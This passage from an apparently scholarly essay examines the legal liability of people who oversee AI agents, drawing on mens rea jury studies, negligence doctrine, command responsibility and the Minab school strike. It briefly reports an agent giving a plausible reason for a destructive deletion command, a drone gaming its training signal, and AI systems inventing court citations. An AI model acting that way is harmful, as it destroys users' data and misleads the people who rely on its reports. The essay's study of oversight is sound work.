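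This approach does not require knowing what she was thinking when she made a particular click. Fatigue is also not always an excuse, since a person can often foresee it. But she must still have been aware of the risk at the earlier time. A new overseer may not realise how tired she will become, or how long it takes to read a request properly. She would become responsible when she found out and carried on.

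The main objection is that the overseer's employer often made the earlier choice. Decina could have asked someone else to drive, but an overseer may have no say in how many requests the agent sends her, and may fear losing her job if she leaves the queue unfinished. If she told her manager that she could read only 160 requests and the manager ordered her to clear all 400, the manager took the risk more clearly than she did. She would still have some responsibility if she could have left the dangerous requests waiting without serious consequences for herself. Under a fair rule, her liability would therefore depend on whether she knew the workload was unmanageable and had a realistic way to refuse it, slow it down or report it.

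Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that people should oversee agents largely by setting rules and limits before the agents act, because checking every action would defeat the purpose of using an agent. They propose that the person who sets the limits is then morally answerable for what the agent does, even if she was not at fault, because she had an opportunity to take precautions. This is a milder form of responsibility and does not imply that she deserves punishment. It suits someone who set sensible limits and was unlucky, whereas recklessness requires that she knew the limits left a serious danger and had no good reason for accepting it.

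### Whether jurors can tell knowledge from recklessness

In doubting juries, Lord Diplock anticipated a question that Shen, Hoffman and colleagues later tested in *Sorting Guilty Minds* (2011). They ran online experiments with 1,326 Americans and wrote 30 stories about a man named John who causes some harm. In one story, he leaves planks on a bike trail and they make two cyclists crash. Each story had five versions, which differed only in a sentence about John's state of mind. In one experiment, 201 people read 30 stories each and matched John's state of mind to definitions based on the Code.

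In the first of three follow-up experiments, Ginther and colleagues used clearer definitions and asked a separate group to rate, from 0 to 9, how severely John deserved to be punished. The table shows the 2011 sorting results beside these 2014 punishment ratings.

| John's state of mind | Correctly identified (2011) | Average punishment (2014) |
|---|---|---|
| Purposeful | 78% | 5.7 |
| Knowing | 50% | 4.9 |
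| Reckless | 40% | 4.8 |
| Negligent | 48% | 3.4 |
| Blameless | 88% | 1.4 |

Owen Jones, one of the researchers, told Blanding (2020) that asking jurors to separate knowledge from recklessness is "practically flipping a coin". The comparison is a little unfair to the participants, who had five options and would have been right only 20% of the time by guessing. But the stories described John's thoughts almost directly, and nine criminal law professors sorted the same stories with 84% accuracy.

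When Ginther and colleagues changed "realizes it is very likely" to "realizes there is some risk", the share of people who recognised recklessness rose from 42% to 70%. Across all the revised phrases, the share was 59%. Recognising recklessness more often did not change how participants punished it. They still punished it about as severely as knowledge, which suggests that many of them saw no moral difference between the two when John had no good reason to take the risk.

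When Shen and colleagues wrote their paper, Colorado law required a sentence of 16 to 48 years for a knowing killing, while a reckless one carried two to six years and could lead to probation instead. If jurors cannot reliably distinguish knowledge from recklessness, similar defendants may receive very different sentences.

Later experiments give some reasons for optimism. The earlier ones concerned only what John knew about the results of his actions. *Decoding Guilty Minds* (Ginther, Shen and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people could judge what he knew about existing facts, such as whether a briefcase contained drugs. With little or no training, participants applied the Code's categories largely as its drafters had assumed. In *Modeling guilty minds*, 212 people read stories about smuggling and inferred the smuggler's state of mind from his behaviour. They too distinguished the categories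 systematically, and they treated knowledge as different in kind from awareness of a very high risk.

Jurors could be asked whether an overseer knew an existing fact, such as that the folder held live records, or whether she knew what would result, such as customers losing their data. The experiments suggest that jurors may find the first kind of question easier. A drafter could therefore define the offence by what the overseer knew about the request and leave its consequences to sentencing.

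Other findings are less reassuring. The 2018 participants tended to think recklessness was enough for punishment in cases where the law usually requires knowledge. In *Modeling guilty minds*, people judged the smuggler more harshly if someone had offered to pay him, so a bonus for clearing the queue might count against an overseer. *When Does Knowledge Become Intent?* (Mueller, Solan and Darley, 2012) asked people about an employer whose worker had been electrocuted. According to Ginther and colleagues, 35% said the employer had acted intentionally even when he had believed the chance of the injury was only 3%.

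Jurors' judgments about a person's mental state also depend on which mental states the instructions describe. In five studies, Mott and Solomon found that mock jurors were less likely to say someone had acted "knowingly" if the instructions also mentioned "recklessly", and less likely to say "recklessly" if they mentioned "negligently". Two juries with the same evidence about an overseer could therefore reach different conclusions because one judge described an extra category.

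An objective standard might not remove the problem. *Jurors use mental state information to assess breach in negligence cases* reports four studies in which 782 mock jurors were supposed to judge only whether someone's actions were reasonable, but also considered what the person had been thinking.

The distinction between knowledge and recklessness may be real even if jurors struggle with it. *Predicting the knowledge-recklessness distinction in the human brain* (2017) used brain scans to predict, with high accuracy, whether participants were in a knowing or a reckless state. But this cannot help a court, because nobody will have scanned the overseer's brain when she approved the agent's action.

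These experiments are all simpler than a trial, where jurors hear conflicting evidence and discuss it, but they still give a drafter good reason not to make a large difference in punishment depend on whether an overseer was knowing or reckless. Shen and colleagues suggest clearer jury instructions, new definitions or abandoning the distinction, perhaps only for homicide. A rule for overseers could set the same maximum penalty for both mental states and let the judge decide how much the overseer's certainty should add to the sentence. The punishment ratings give more support to the line between recklessness and negligence, since participants punished John noticeably less when he was unaware of the risk.

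## Objective reasonableness: what the overseer should have noticed

An overseer who never thinks of the danger may still be negligent under a standard of objective reasonableness, though she is not reckless. Her honest belief that a request was harmless does not protect her if a reasonable person in her job would have known better.

The classic case is *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), which appears in Open Casebook's *The Modern Negligence Standard*. Menlove kept a haystack near his neighbour's cottages although people had warned him that it might catch fire. It did, and the cottages burned. His lawyers argued that he had honestly used his best judgement. The court held him to the caution of an ordinary prudent person, because a standard that varied with each defendant's intelligence would be too uncertain to apply.

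### What a claimant must prove

*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) lists the five elements of a US negligence claim: a duty of care, a breach of that duty, factual causation, proximate causation and an injury.

A judge decides whether the defendant owed the injured person a duty. In most states this depends heavily on whether the harm was foreseeable, though a few, including Arizona and Wisconsin, consider foreseeability only in later steps of the negligence analysis. The duty requirement can be a serious obstacle to a claim when an agent's mistake costs people money without hurting anyone, because negligence law protects people from physical injury more readily than from financial loss. Ramakrishnan proposes widening the duty to cover economic and emotional injury when an AI model's behaviour closely resembles serious human wrongdoing.

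A jury usually decides whether there was a breach. The American Law Institute's summary of the law, quoted in Open Casebook's *Breach of Duty*, lists three main factors: how likely harm was, how severe it might be, and how burdensome it would have been to prevent. The jury is supposed to judge the risk, not the result. Abungu repeats an example of two friends who drive home equally drunk. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers, but they are equally negligent. By the same logic, two overseers who approve similar requests unread are equally careless, even if only one of the requests turns out harmful.

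Factual causation requires that reasonable care would probably have prevented the harm. Proximate causation requires a close enough connection between the carelessness and the injury, which usually means that the injury was the general kind of harm that was foreseeable.

### The price of one more minute

A well-known way to decide what care is reasonable comes from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). The case concerned a missing overseer. The barge *Anna C* broke loose in New York harbour and sank with its cargo of flour. The attendant employed by the barge's owner to look after it had been ashore for 21 hours. Hand held that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours and must bear part of the loss.

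Hand reasoned that a precaution is due if its burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L):

B < P × L

Suppose an overseer costs her employer $60 an hour, so each extra minute on a request costs $1. One request in 1,000 is harmful, and at her usual pace she catches half of the harmful ones. One extra minute would raise her catch rate to 70%, a second to 74% and a third to 75%. P must be the reduction in the chance of harm from each extra minute, because she would catch some harmful requests anyway and miss others regardless. For the first extra minute, P is 0.0002 (0.001 × 0.20).

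| Extra minute | Catch rate | Expected saving if the harm costs $50,000 | Expected saving if the harm costs $2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% to 70% | $10.00 | $0.40 |
| Second | 70% to 74% | $2.00 | $0.08 |
| Third | 74% to 75% | $0.50 | $0.02 |

If the harm would cost $50,000, reasonable care requires the overseer to spend two extra minutes reviewing the request, but not a third. If the harm would cost $2,000, even the first extra minute is not worth the $1 it costs. An overseer who takes the two minutes when they are required is not negligent, even though she will still miss about a quarter of harmful requests.

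The same figures show why causation can be hard to prove. If she approved a harmful request without reading it, she would have had a 74% chance of catching it with reasonable care, so her carelessness probably caused the loss. But if she read it at her usual pace, the result is different. At that pace she would miss 50 of 100 harmful requests, and with the two extra minutes she would have caught 24 of those 50, or 48%. Civil courts usually require a probability above 50% that the carelessness caused the loss, so she could be careless and still not be liable.

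Applying the formula also assumes that she has enough time. With 400 requests in an eight-hour shift, two more minutes on each would take over 13 hours. If every request carried the larger risk, her employer should pay for those hours, since they would cost $800 and save an expected $4,800. She cannot hire anyone, but she can sort the requests before reading them. If 20 of the 400 could do $50,000 of damage, she could give each of those two extra minutes by taking about six seconds from each of the others. A reasonable overseer with too much to read would therefore give the riskier requests more time, and a court could fairly blame her for rushing through a database deletion while studying font changes closely.

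Real deployers rarely know these figures so exactly. They can estimate the catch rate with seeded tests, but they will often have to guess how frequent rare harms are. The formula still helps show which figure the two sides disagree about.

### Objective standards for machines without intentions

A court can apply Hand's formula without deciding what an AI agent intended, so the formula suits the objective standards that Ayres and Balkin want for AI programs. They suggest that the law could treat a program as intending the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or could hold the people behind it to an objective standard of conduct. They compare the program to an employee acting for an employer, and argue that nobody should owe less care because a program has replaced a person. A bank that must supervise the clerk who pays its invoices should also have to supervise an AI agent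 that pays them.

Ayres and Balkin treat individual users differently from the people and companies that design, deploy and host AI systems. A user who publishes a chatbot's false statement about another person remains subject to ordinary defamation law, which sometimes depends on what the publisher knew. Ayres and Balkin add that users should take reasonable steps to check such statements, but expect that some systems may become accurate enough for people to reasonably rely on them.

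That concession applies to overseers too. As an agent makes fewer mistakes, each minute of checking prevents less harm, and rare mistakes are harder to spot. But people may give a reliable agent riskier work. If one request in 100,000 were harmful and would cause $50 million in damage, a minute of checking that raised the chance of catching it by 20 percentage points would still be worth $100.

### When a human cannot check the output

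Htin objects that the burden in Hand's formula is often undefined for human oversight. His example is a hospital that uses AI to find tumours from image patterns that no human can see. A doctor cannot confirm the finding by looking harder, so the burden of checking "effectively approaches infinity". Courts then have no clear idea what a reasonable doctor should have done. Htin fears they will reason backwards from the accident and assume someone must have failed to take a precaution.

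He proposes replacing the vague burden with duties that a court can verify. Deployers would have to use a recognised method for designing how people and AI work together. Under one such design, a judge would write down her reasons before seeing an AI system's risk score, so that the score could not influence them. Developers would have to show that they had followed a technical standard. If an AI system caused a harm that nobody could explain, the law would presume the developer negligent until it showed that it had followed the standard. Both deployers and developers would have to monitor the system after release and report failures. The developer's burden in the formula would then be the cost of meeting the standard.

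Htin is right that people need to know in advance what care requires. But the formula still gives a clear answer when the burden is infinite, which is that the doctor was not negligent for failing to do the impossible. She may have been negligent for skipping something she could do, such as ordering another test, and the hospital may have been negligent for relying on her to check the image.

Verifiable duties also carry a risk, because an organisation can complete every document and still have overseers who miss nearly every bad action. Htin would treat compliance with a recognised standard as good evidence of reasonable care. That defence would be safer if the standard required the deployer to measure how many bad actions its overseers catch, since otherwise it could protect a deployer whose oversight exists only on paper.

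### Harm by a route nobody predicted

An AI agent may take hundreds of steps that nobody chose or predicted. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) explains that this is difficult for negligence law because the user may not have fully chosen the harmful path and the developer may not have specifically foreseen it. The outcome of a case can therefore depend on how precisely the harm had to be foreseeable.

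Giannini and Kwik (2023), in *Negligence Failures and Negligence Fixes*, use the example of a self-driving car's owner to distinguish three levels of foreseeability. The owner might have to foresee the exact result, such as the death of a particular family, or a category of harm, such as injury to pedestrians, or only that "something might go wrong". Requiring the first level would excuse almost everyone, while the last would cover anyone who uses a machine, because every machine sometimes fails.

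US courts often work at the middle level, and can find harm foreseeable even when it results from a strange sequence of events. Abungu cites a 1938 New York case in which a taxi crashed into a building and loosened a stone, which fell and killed a bystander while people were removing the taxi. The court held that the death was foreseeable. Abungu wants courts to be at least as generous to people injured by autonomous agents, and to accept that such agents may foreseeably cause physical injury through malfunction, misuse or pursuit of the wrong goal, even if nobody could have predicted the exact steps.

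His reason is that developers could build simpler systems that people understand better, but choose opaque and independent ones because these perform better, so they should not be able to use the resulting unpredictability as a defence. Whether or not this argument is fair to developers, it does not apply to an overseer who had no part in the design. The agent's opacity is a reason to doubt that she could have noticed the problem.

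In *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, Selbst (2020) is less worried about bizarre machine behaviour when a person stays in control. He discusses a drone whose trainers wanted it to fly to the centre of a circle. Whenever it left the circle, they switched it off and put it back in the middle, so it learned to head for the edge. Selbst points out that a human pilot told to leave the circle would see that the instruction made no sense and ignore it. He also expects the categories of harm to remain familiar as long as each AI tool has a single purpose.

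An agent's harmful request can look sensible. Grigorev's agent gave a plausible reason for the command that destroyed his course platform. This kind of harm was foreseeable, because a command called "destroy" can obviously delete the wrong thing. The way it happened was much harder to foresee, because it depended on a swapped file that he had not noticed. A court that considered only the kind of harm could hold that the loss was within the scope of his responsibility, but it would still have to decide whether he had been careless. For that, it would do better to ask whether a reasonable person would have requested a list of what the command would delete, which he could have done without predicting the swap.

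### Whether to punish people who did not notice

Making a careless overseer pay for a loss is easier to justify than convicting her of a crime. Some philosophers argue that the law should never punish people for risks they did not notice, however obvious.

In the chapter *Negligence* of their book *Crime and Culpability* (2009), Alexander and Ferzan reject the idea that someone deserves punishment merely for missing a risk she had a fair chance to see. They imagine parents who leave a small child in a running bath, go down to greet their dinner guests and forget about the child, who drowns. Alexander and Ferzan accept that the parents were negligent but deny that they were culpable, because the risk was not in their minds, so they never chose to take it. Simons notes in *Retributivism Refined—or Run Amok?* that Alexander and Ferzan would require conscious awareness of risk for every crime.

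*Punishing the Awkward, the Stupid, the Weak, and the Selfish* (Moore and Hurd, 2011) also starts from the point that a negligent person does not choose to do or risk harm. It examines several explanations of why she might still deserve blame. She may have had the ability to notice the danger and failed to use it, or she may have a character flaw that she should have corrected earlier. Moore and Hurd argue that these explanations cover different kinds of failing, and that no single one justifies punishing negligence in general. Hurd has made a similar argument against civil liability for negligence, but fewer people accept it.

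The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart defended punishment for some negligence. He would have a court ask whether the person failed to take precautions that a reasonable person with normal capacities would have taken, and whether she could have taken them, given her own mental and physical capacities. He thought "I just didn't think" is often a poor excuse, because most people can stop and think. In a passage that Greenberg quotes in *But What Does that Say About Me?*, Hart also requires that the person have had "a fair opportunity to exercise these capacities".

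The second question would require the law to account for the limits of human attention. An overseer who has 72 seconds for a request that takes three minutes to read has the capacity to read it but not a fair opportunity. The answer is less clear when she has enough time, reads carefully and still misses the danger. She might catch a similar request three times out of four, so in one sense she could have caught this one, but trying harder would not have guaranteed it.

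Greenberg explains that Joseph Raz holds people responsible for lapses within their "domain of secure competence", the things they can do easily. For an overseer, that domain includes opening a request before approving it, but not spotting every harmful line in it. A legislature that wanted to punish negligent overseers could therefore make it an offence to approve requests of a dangerous class without opening them, but not to misjudge them after opening them.

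Greenberg thinks that neither Hart nor Raz has fully answered the sceptics, because a lapse that someone could have avoided may still reveal nothing bad about her. He would punish only lapses that show ill will or too little concern for other people. An overseer who leaves deletion requests unopened because she can't be bothered with customers' data would be punishable, but someone who forgets to open one request after a night at her child's bedside probably would not. *Minding Negligence* answers the sceptics differently, arguing that criminal negligence involves an actual state of mind, such as a driver's dangerously insufficient attention, and not just the absence of awareness. On that view, evidence that the overseer was watching a film matters because it shows where her attention was.

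These replies plausibly support punishing a narrow group of careless overseers. They give much less support to a general crime of failing to notice what an agent was about to do, especially since even negligence under the Model Penal Code requires a gross departure from reasonable care.

### Which reasonable overseer

Every objective test needs a benchmark, and the result can depend on which one the court chooses. The court could compare the overseer's conduct with that of an ideal reader, with the customary practice of the trade, or with the measured performance of trained peers.

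The ideal reader opens every request, understands it and never gets tired. Negligence law already comes close to this standard. Selbst cites the legal scholar Mark Grady, who observed that the reasonable person is unlike any real one because she never forgets a precaution. A driver who looks away from the road for two seconds at the wrong moment is liable, although every driver does this occasionally. Selbst calls this a "pocket of strict liability" within negligence and says we accept it because such cases are exceptional. With AI, such cases may become common, because supervising a machine can require more attention than the average person can sustain.

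He illustrates the choice with drivers who must take over from a partly automated car. If the law demanded extraordinary attention from them, fewer people would use such cars, but if it demanded only what an average driver can manage, more injured people would go uncompensated. For overseers, an ideal-reader standard would be simple to apply, but it would make them insurers of the agent's mistakes.

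A standard based on customary practice is more lenient and more realistic. If most competent engineers accept code that passes its tests, an engineer who does the same can say that she did her job normally. But a whole trade can be careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs without working radios missed the weather warnings and lost their barges in a storm. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand held that an entire industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Claude Code's users approve almost all of its requests, so quick approval may well be customary, but that would not make it reasonable to quickly approve a command that deletes live records.

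The third benchmark would compare the overseer with real peers rather than an imaginary one. A deployer or court could give the disputed request to trained people in the same job, with the same screen, the same amount of time and a normal queue of harmless requests around it. If 17 out of 20 stopped it, the overseer would need to explain why she didn't. If only three did, her failure to stop it would be very weak evidence of carelessness. The peers should not know which request is being tested, because knowing could change how they perform, just as radiologists' results in a laboratory can differ from their results in a clinic.

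Measured performance has problems too. If only 20 people are tested, a result near the middle proves little. If every peer is exhausted, their poor results don't show how people would perform under the conditions a decent employer would arrange. Low scores should therefore excuse the overseer but not the deployer. The whole group may also have stopped reading. Anthropic's testers missed most of the planted dangerous commands, so almost any approval would count as reasonable under a standard based only on their results.

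A sensible standard would therefore use the benchmarks for different questions. The overseer should do what she can reliably do, such as opening high-risk requests and following a workable procedure, even if her colleagues don't. Her peers' measured performance is a better test of whether she should have recognised the danger once she had read the request. Common practice would be useful evidence on both points but should not settle either.

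### Judging after the harm

Whichever benchmark a court chooses, it will be judging the overseer after something has gone wrong. People who know the outcome of an event tend to think the outcome was more predictable than it was, an error psychologists call hindsight bias.

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested how hindsight affects judgments of negligence. They asked some participants whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. They told others that the city had not taken the precaution and that a flood had followed, then asked whether the city had been negligent. About three-quarters of the first group thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the cost. A majority of the second group thought the city had been negligent in not taking the precaution.

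Experts can make a related error by letting the severity of an injury change their view of the care that preceded it. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, asked 112 anaesthetists to review cases in which patients had been harmed. Each case had two versions, identical except that the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. When the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, the share of reviewers who rated the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points.

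Hindsight can distort the probability used in Hand's formula. In the earlier example, an extra minute was not worth $1 when the loss was $2,000 and one request in 1,000 was harmful. If a juror who knows about the deletion thinks the chance was one in 100, the minute appears to be worth $4 and the overseer appears negligent. An accident can be legitimate evidence that a risk was higher than people thought, but the overseer did not have that evidence when she clicked.

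US courts recognise the problem of hindsight bias, and Abungu notes that they try to judge a breach by what the defendant knew or should have known at the time. But telling people to do this may not be enough. Kamin and Rachlinski gave one group instructions designed to counter the bias, and its verdicts did not differ significantly from those of the group without them.

Controlling what people see is probably more effective. A jury in a lawsuit will always know that something went wrong, but an expert witness doesn't have to. Lawyers could give the expert a batch of requests that includes the disputed one, without saying which it is or what happened, and ask which requests a reasonable overseer would stop. To show that the danger was visible, the expert would have to pick out the disputed request, and her choices would also show how many harmless requests she would have blocked. A deployer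 can do the same in an internal investigation before telling the reviewer about the harm.

Rules written in advance also help, because a court can check whether the overseer followed them without re-estimating the risk. If the rule was to open every deletion request and confirm the folder's owner, whether she did so does not depend on what happened to the folder. Hindsight can still affect whether a jury thinks the rule was adequate, so the deployer should record why it chose the rule and what tests supported it. Htin's verifiable duties have the same advantage, which may be the best reason to adopt them even where they do not fully define reasonable care.

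## What commanders, directors and lawyers are already held to

Military commanders, company directors and lawyers can already be held responsible for work they did not do themselves, but the law sets each group a different standard. A commander can be guilty because he should have known that his troops were committing crimes, but a director who fails to notice wrongdoing is usually liable only if she acted in bad faith. Lawyers must make reasonable enquiries before they sign a court filing, even if an AI system wrote it.

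### Military commanders and civilian superiors

General Tomoyuki Yamashita commanded Japan's forces in the Philippines near the end of the Second World War, when his troops murdered thousands of civilians. A US military commission tried him in Manila in 1945. He said American attacks had cut his communications, so he could neither learn what his troops were doing nor stop them. The commission convicted him of failing to control them, without expressly finding that he knew about the killings. The Supreme Court refused to intervene (*In re Yamashita*, 1946), and the army hanged him. Justice Murphy objected in his dissent that American forces had done all they could to destroy Yamashita's control over his troops, and the commission had then condemned him for lacking it.

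Many lawyers read the Yamashita case as imposing something close to strict liability. But prosecutors had argued that crimes on such a scale could only have happened if Yamashita had permitted or ordered them, so the commission may have inferred that he knew. American practice later changed. At the 1971 court martial of Captain Ernest Medina over the My Lai massacre in Vietnam, the judge told the jury that Medina was responsible only if he had actually known of the killings, and the jury acquitted him.

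The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), sets separate standards for military and civilian superiors. Under Article 28, as reproduced in Public.Law's *Rome Statute*, a military commander is responsible for his forces' crimes if he knew or "owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known" about them. Other superiors are responsible only if they knew or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" the crimes, according to the provision quoted in the University of Nottingham's *Superior / subordinate relationship (military)*. Prosecutors must also prove that the superior had effective control over the perpetrators and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish the crimes.

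If a report of killings sits unopened in a commander's inbox for a week, a court could find that he should have read it. A civilian minister in the same position could argue that she never consciously disregarded the report because she hadn't seen it. The civilian standard is also narrower than ordinary recklessness, because the information must clearly indicate crimes, not just a risk of them.

The United States proposed this split at the Rome conference. Its delegates argued that a commander is in charge of a lethal force and backed by a system of military discipline, while a civilian superior usually runs a bureaucracy and has weaker powers to punish. On this view, a commander has a greater duty to find out what his subordinates are doing because he has more power to find out and to act on what he learns.

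Critics object to convicting a commander of an intentional crime when he was only negligent. The tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda avoided this problem by requiring that a superior have some information that put him on notice. The ICC has not settled it. In 2016 it convicted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader, of crimes that his troops had committed in the Central African Republic. The judges found that he had actually known about the crimes, so they did not have to decide whether negligence was enough. The appeals judges acquitted him in 2018 by three votes to two. The majority thought the trial judges had not properly considered how hard it was for him to investigate and discipline troops in another country.

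Many countries have similar rules in their own law. In guidelines written when the ICC had 123 member states, the Case Matrix Network counted at least 16 that had adopted all or many of Article 28's requirements for commanders, and at least 50 others with related provisions. But there have been too few prosecutions to tell whether "should have known" makes commanders more watchful than a standard of actual knowledge would.

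### Why an AI system is not a subordinate

Command responsibility is a poor fit for people who supervise AI agents. Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, argues that an AI system cannot be a subordinate. He cites Alessandra Spadaro's 2023 article *A Weapon Is No Subordinate*, which makes the same argument. Controlling a weapon or an algorithm is different in kind from controlling people, who can understand an order and choose to disobey it. The doctrine also usually requires that a subordinate commit a crime, which an AI system cannot do because it cannot form a guilty mind.

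Coco imagines a general who sends an autonomous weapon into a city even though he knows it has mistaken civilians for fighters before. The weapon destroys a school. If soldiers had deliberately attacked the school, the general could be liable for failing to stop them, but Coco thinks it is unclear whether the same doctrine covers a machine. A prosecutor might do better to charge the general for his own decision to use the weapon.

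Some scholars would still apply the doctrine, and Coco accepts that it covers a commander whose human subordinates misuse AI to commit crimes. Courts would then have to decide what the commander should have known about a system that may behave in new ways. A strict court might expect him to have technical understanding, while a more lenient one might ask only what was reasonable given the system's unpredictability. Coco also mentions avoiding this problem by treating a superior's failure to supervise as a separate offence. Lawmakers could then extend the duty to supervise to AI systems, although he thinks this would require significant legal development.

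If a legislature copied Article 28 into a law on AI agents, an overseer could argue that her agent had committed no crime that she should have known about. The law would instead have to give her a direct duty to supervise the agent. The doctrine better fits a manager of human overseers, who can ask them for reports and discipline anyone who approves requests without reading them.

### The Minab school strike

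On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab while children were in class. The US military used Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from Palantir, in that day's attacks. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had still not released the findings of its investigation by 26 November. The evidence for what happened varies in strength.

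| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| The strike killed more than 150 people, most of them children | Iranian officials and several independent accounts, with totals ranging from 156 to at least 175 |
| The missile was American | Video and satellite analysis by the investigative group Bellingcat, and press reports of an initial US military inquiry |
| A wall had separated the school from the neighbouring military base since 2016 | Satellite images that Human Rights Watch reviewed |
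| Officers used outdated data to set the target's coordinates | Press accounts of the preliminary investigation |
| Officials ignored warnings and relied too much on AI | Press reports citing US officials |
| Who approved the target, what they saw and how long they had | Not public |

Accounts of AI's role in the Minab school strike have changed. In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (March 2026), Marta Bo relied on early New York Times reporting and thought human error was the key factor. By September, IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) had reported that an unreleased Pentagon review identified old intelligence, cuts to civilian-harm prevention staff and reliance on Palantir's system as contributing causes. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's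 *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Bo's account and the review's findings could both be partly right, since an AI system can pass on an old human error to an officer who trusts it.

The choice of standard could decide whether anyone is guilty of a crime. In *The Iranian School Strike* (2026), Rona assumes that the attackers did not know the building was no longer a military one. On that assumption, nobody would be guilty under a rule requiring knowledge that the target was a school.

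A UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that the strike was a war crime. According to The Jerusalem Post's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission found that the United States had been "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and had acted recklessly, which it considered worse than negligence. The mission needed only "reasonable grounds" for its findings, far less than a criminal conviction requires. Its published conclusion is also about a country, while a court trying a particular officer would need evidence of what that officer was aware of. US officials have said their military operations follow the law of armed conflict.

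Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough for a war crime. Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, points to the International Committee of the Red Cross and the Yugoslav tribunal, which both treated reckless attacks on civilians as wilful. The US military generally understands "willfully" to mean deliberately. After US forces struck a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, the military found that some personnel had broken the law of armed conflict but decided that this was not a war crime, because the term usually applied to intentional acts. Kumar describes the discipline that followed as minimal.

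The "should have known" standard in Article 28 of the Rome Statute might not apply, because it concerns what a commander should have known about his subordinates' crimes. If the officers who chose the target made an honest mistake and committed no crime, the commander had no crime to know about. Also, neither the United States nor Iran is a party to the statute. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Minab Revisited* (2026) suggests using Article 92 of the US military code, which punishes dereliction of duty. A prosecutor would have to prove that an officer had a duty, such as verifying the target, and culpably neglected it, but not that he intended to hit a school.

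A fair verdict would also depend on how much time the reviewers had. US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. Reviewers could have had longer than that for each target, since many people can work at once and prepare targets in advance. But Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators had an "exceedingly small" window to review targets.

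People who set up a targeting system have more time. Bo notes that such systems can flag old data and prompt further checks, and argues that failing to configure them properly would breach the duty to take precautions. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* similarly argues that the duty to verify targets should include ensuring that the AI system is accurate and reliable. On this approach, investigators would examine decisions made weeks or months before the strike, as well as the officer who approved the target.

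### Company directors

Directors of a large company cannot watch everything its staff do. Many of the largest US companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose Supreme Court held in 1963 that directors could trust employees until something gave them cause for suspicion. In 1996 a Delaware judge, William Allen, took a stricter view in a case about Caremark, a health care company whose illegal payments for patient referrals had cost it about $250 million. He thought directors must try in good faith to set up a system for learning whether the company is obeying the law. He added that only a sustained or systematic failure to do so would make them liable, and that such a claim was possibly the hardest to win in company law.

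Delaware's Supreme Court adopted Allen's approach in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). AmSouth, a bank, had paid $50 million in fines and penalties after its employees failed to report suspicious transactions. The court held that directors could be liable if they had set up no reporting system, or if they had one and consciously failed to monitor it, for example by ignoring clear warnings. In either case, they must have known that they were not doing their duty. The shareholders who sued lost because AmSouth had compliance staff, training and regular reports to the board. The failure of that system did not prove that the directors had acted in bad faith.

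In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a shareholder claim against the directors of Blue Bell Creameries to go ahead after three people died in a listeria outbreak linked to the company's ice cream. According to the complaint, managers had received several reports of contamination, but the board had no food safety committee, no regular discussion of food safety and no rule requiring managers to report problems. The directors pointed out that the company had followed government safety rules. The court replied that this did not show that the board itself had tried to monitor the central risk of an ice cream business. The case settled, so no court decided whether the directors had acted in bad faith.

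Under this standard, it is enough that directors knew they were failing to monitor the company, even if they didn't know about the harm or think it likely. A similar rule for overseers could cover one who has stopped reading requests. She is not wilfully blind, but she knows she isn't reading them, so nobody would have to prove that she sensed danger in a particular request. The rule would still excuse an overseer who read carelessly but believed she was doing her job.

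Delaware's courts are lenient because directors usually work part-time, companies have to take risks to make money, and judges are prone to hindsight bias. Delaware law also lets companies protect directors from paying damages to the company or its shareholders for carelessness, but not for bad faith. The damages in these cases normally go to the company, whose shareholders chose the directors and profit from the risks it takes. Someone who fell ill after eating Blue Bell ice cream would need a different kind of claim. The argument for leniency is therefore weaker when an AI agent harms a stranger who never agreed to the risk.

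Directors rarely pay these damages themselves. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, insurers paid the $237.5 million settlement of a shareholders' claim against the board. Since *Marchand*, boards have had good reason to discuss their company's main safety risk and record that they did so. It is hard to tell whether those discussions have prevented accidents. In 2023 a Delaware court held that senior managers owe a similar duty within their areas of responsibility, so an executive in charge of a company's AI agents could owe one too.

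### Lawyers who file invented cases

AI systems sometimes invent realistic court decisions, and lawyers may cite them without checking. In US federal courts, Rule 11 of the civil procedure rules covers most papers a lawyer signs. By signing, she certifies that she has made "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances" and that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports her position. Under this objective test, a federal appeals court held in *Park v. Kim* (2024) that a lawyer must at least read the cases she relies on, and so confirm that they exist.

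Some penalties require more than carelessness, as the table shows.

| Possible consequence | What the court must find |
|---|---|
| Rule 11 sanction that the opponent requests | The lawyer did not make a reasonable enquiry |
| Rule 11 sanction that the judge initiates, in New York's federal courts | Subjective bad faith, at least if the lawyer had no chance to withdraw the filing |
| Sanction under a US federal court's inherent powers | Usually bad faith |
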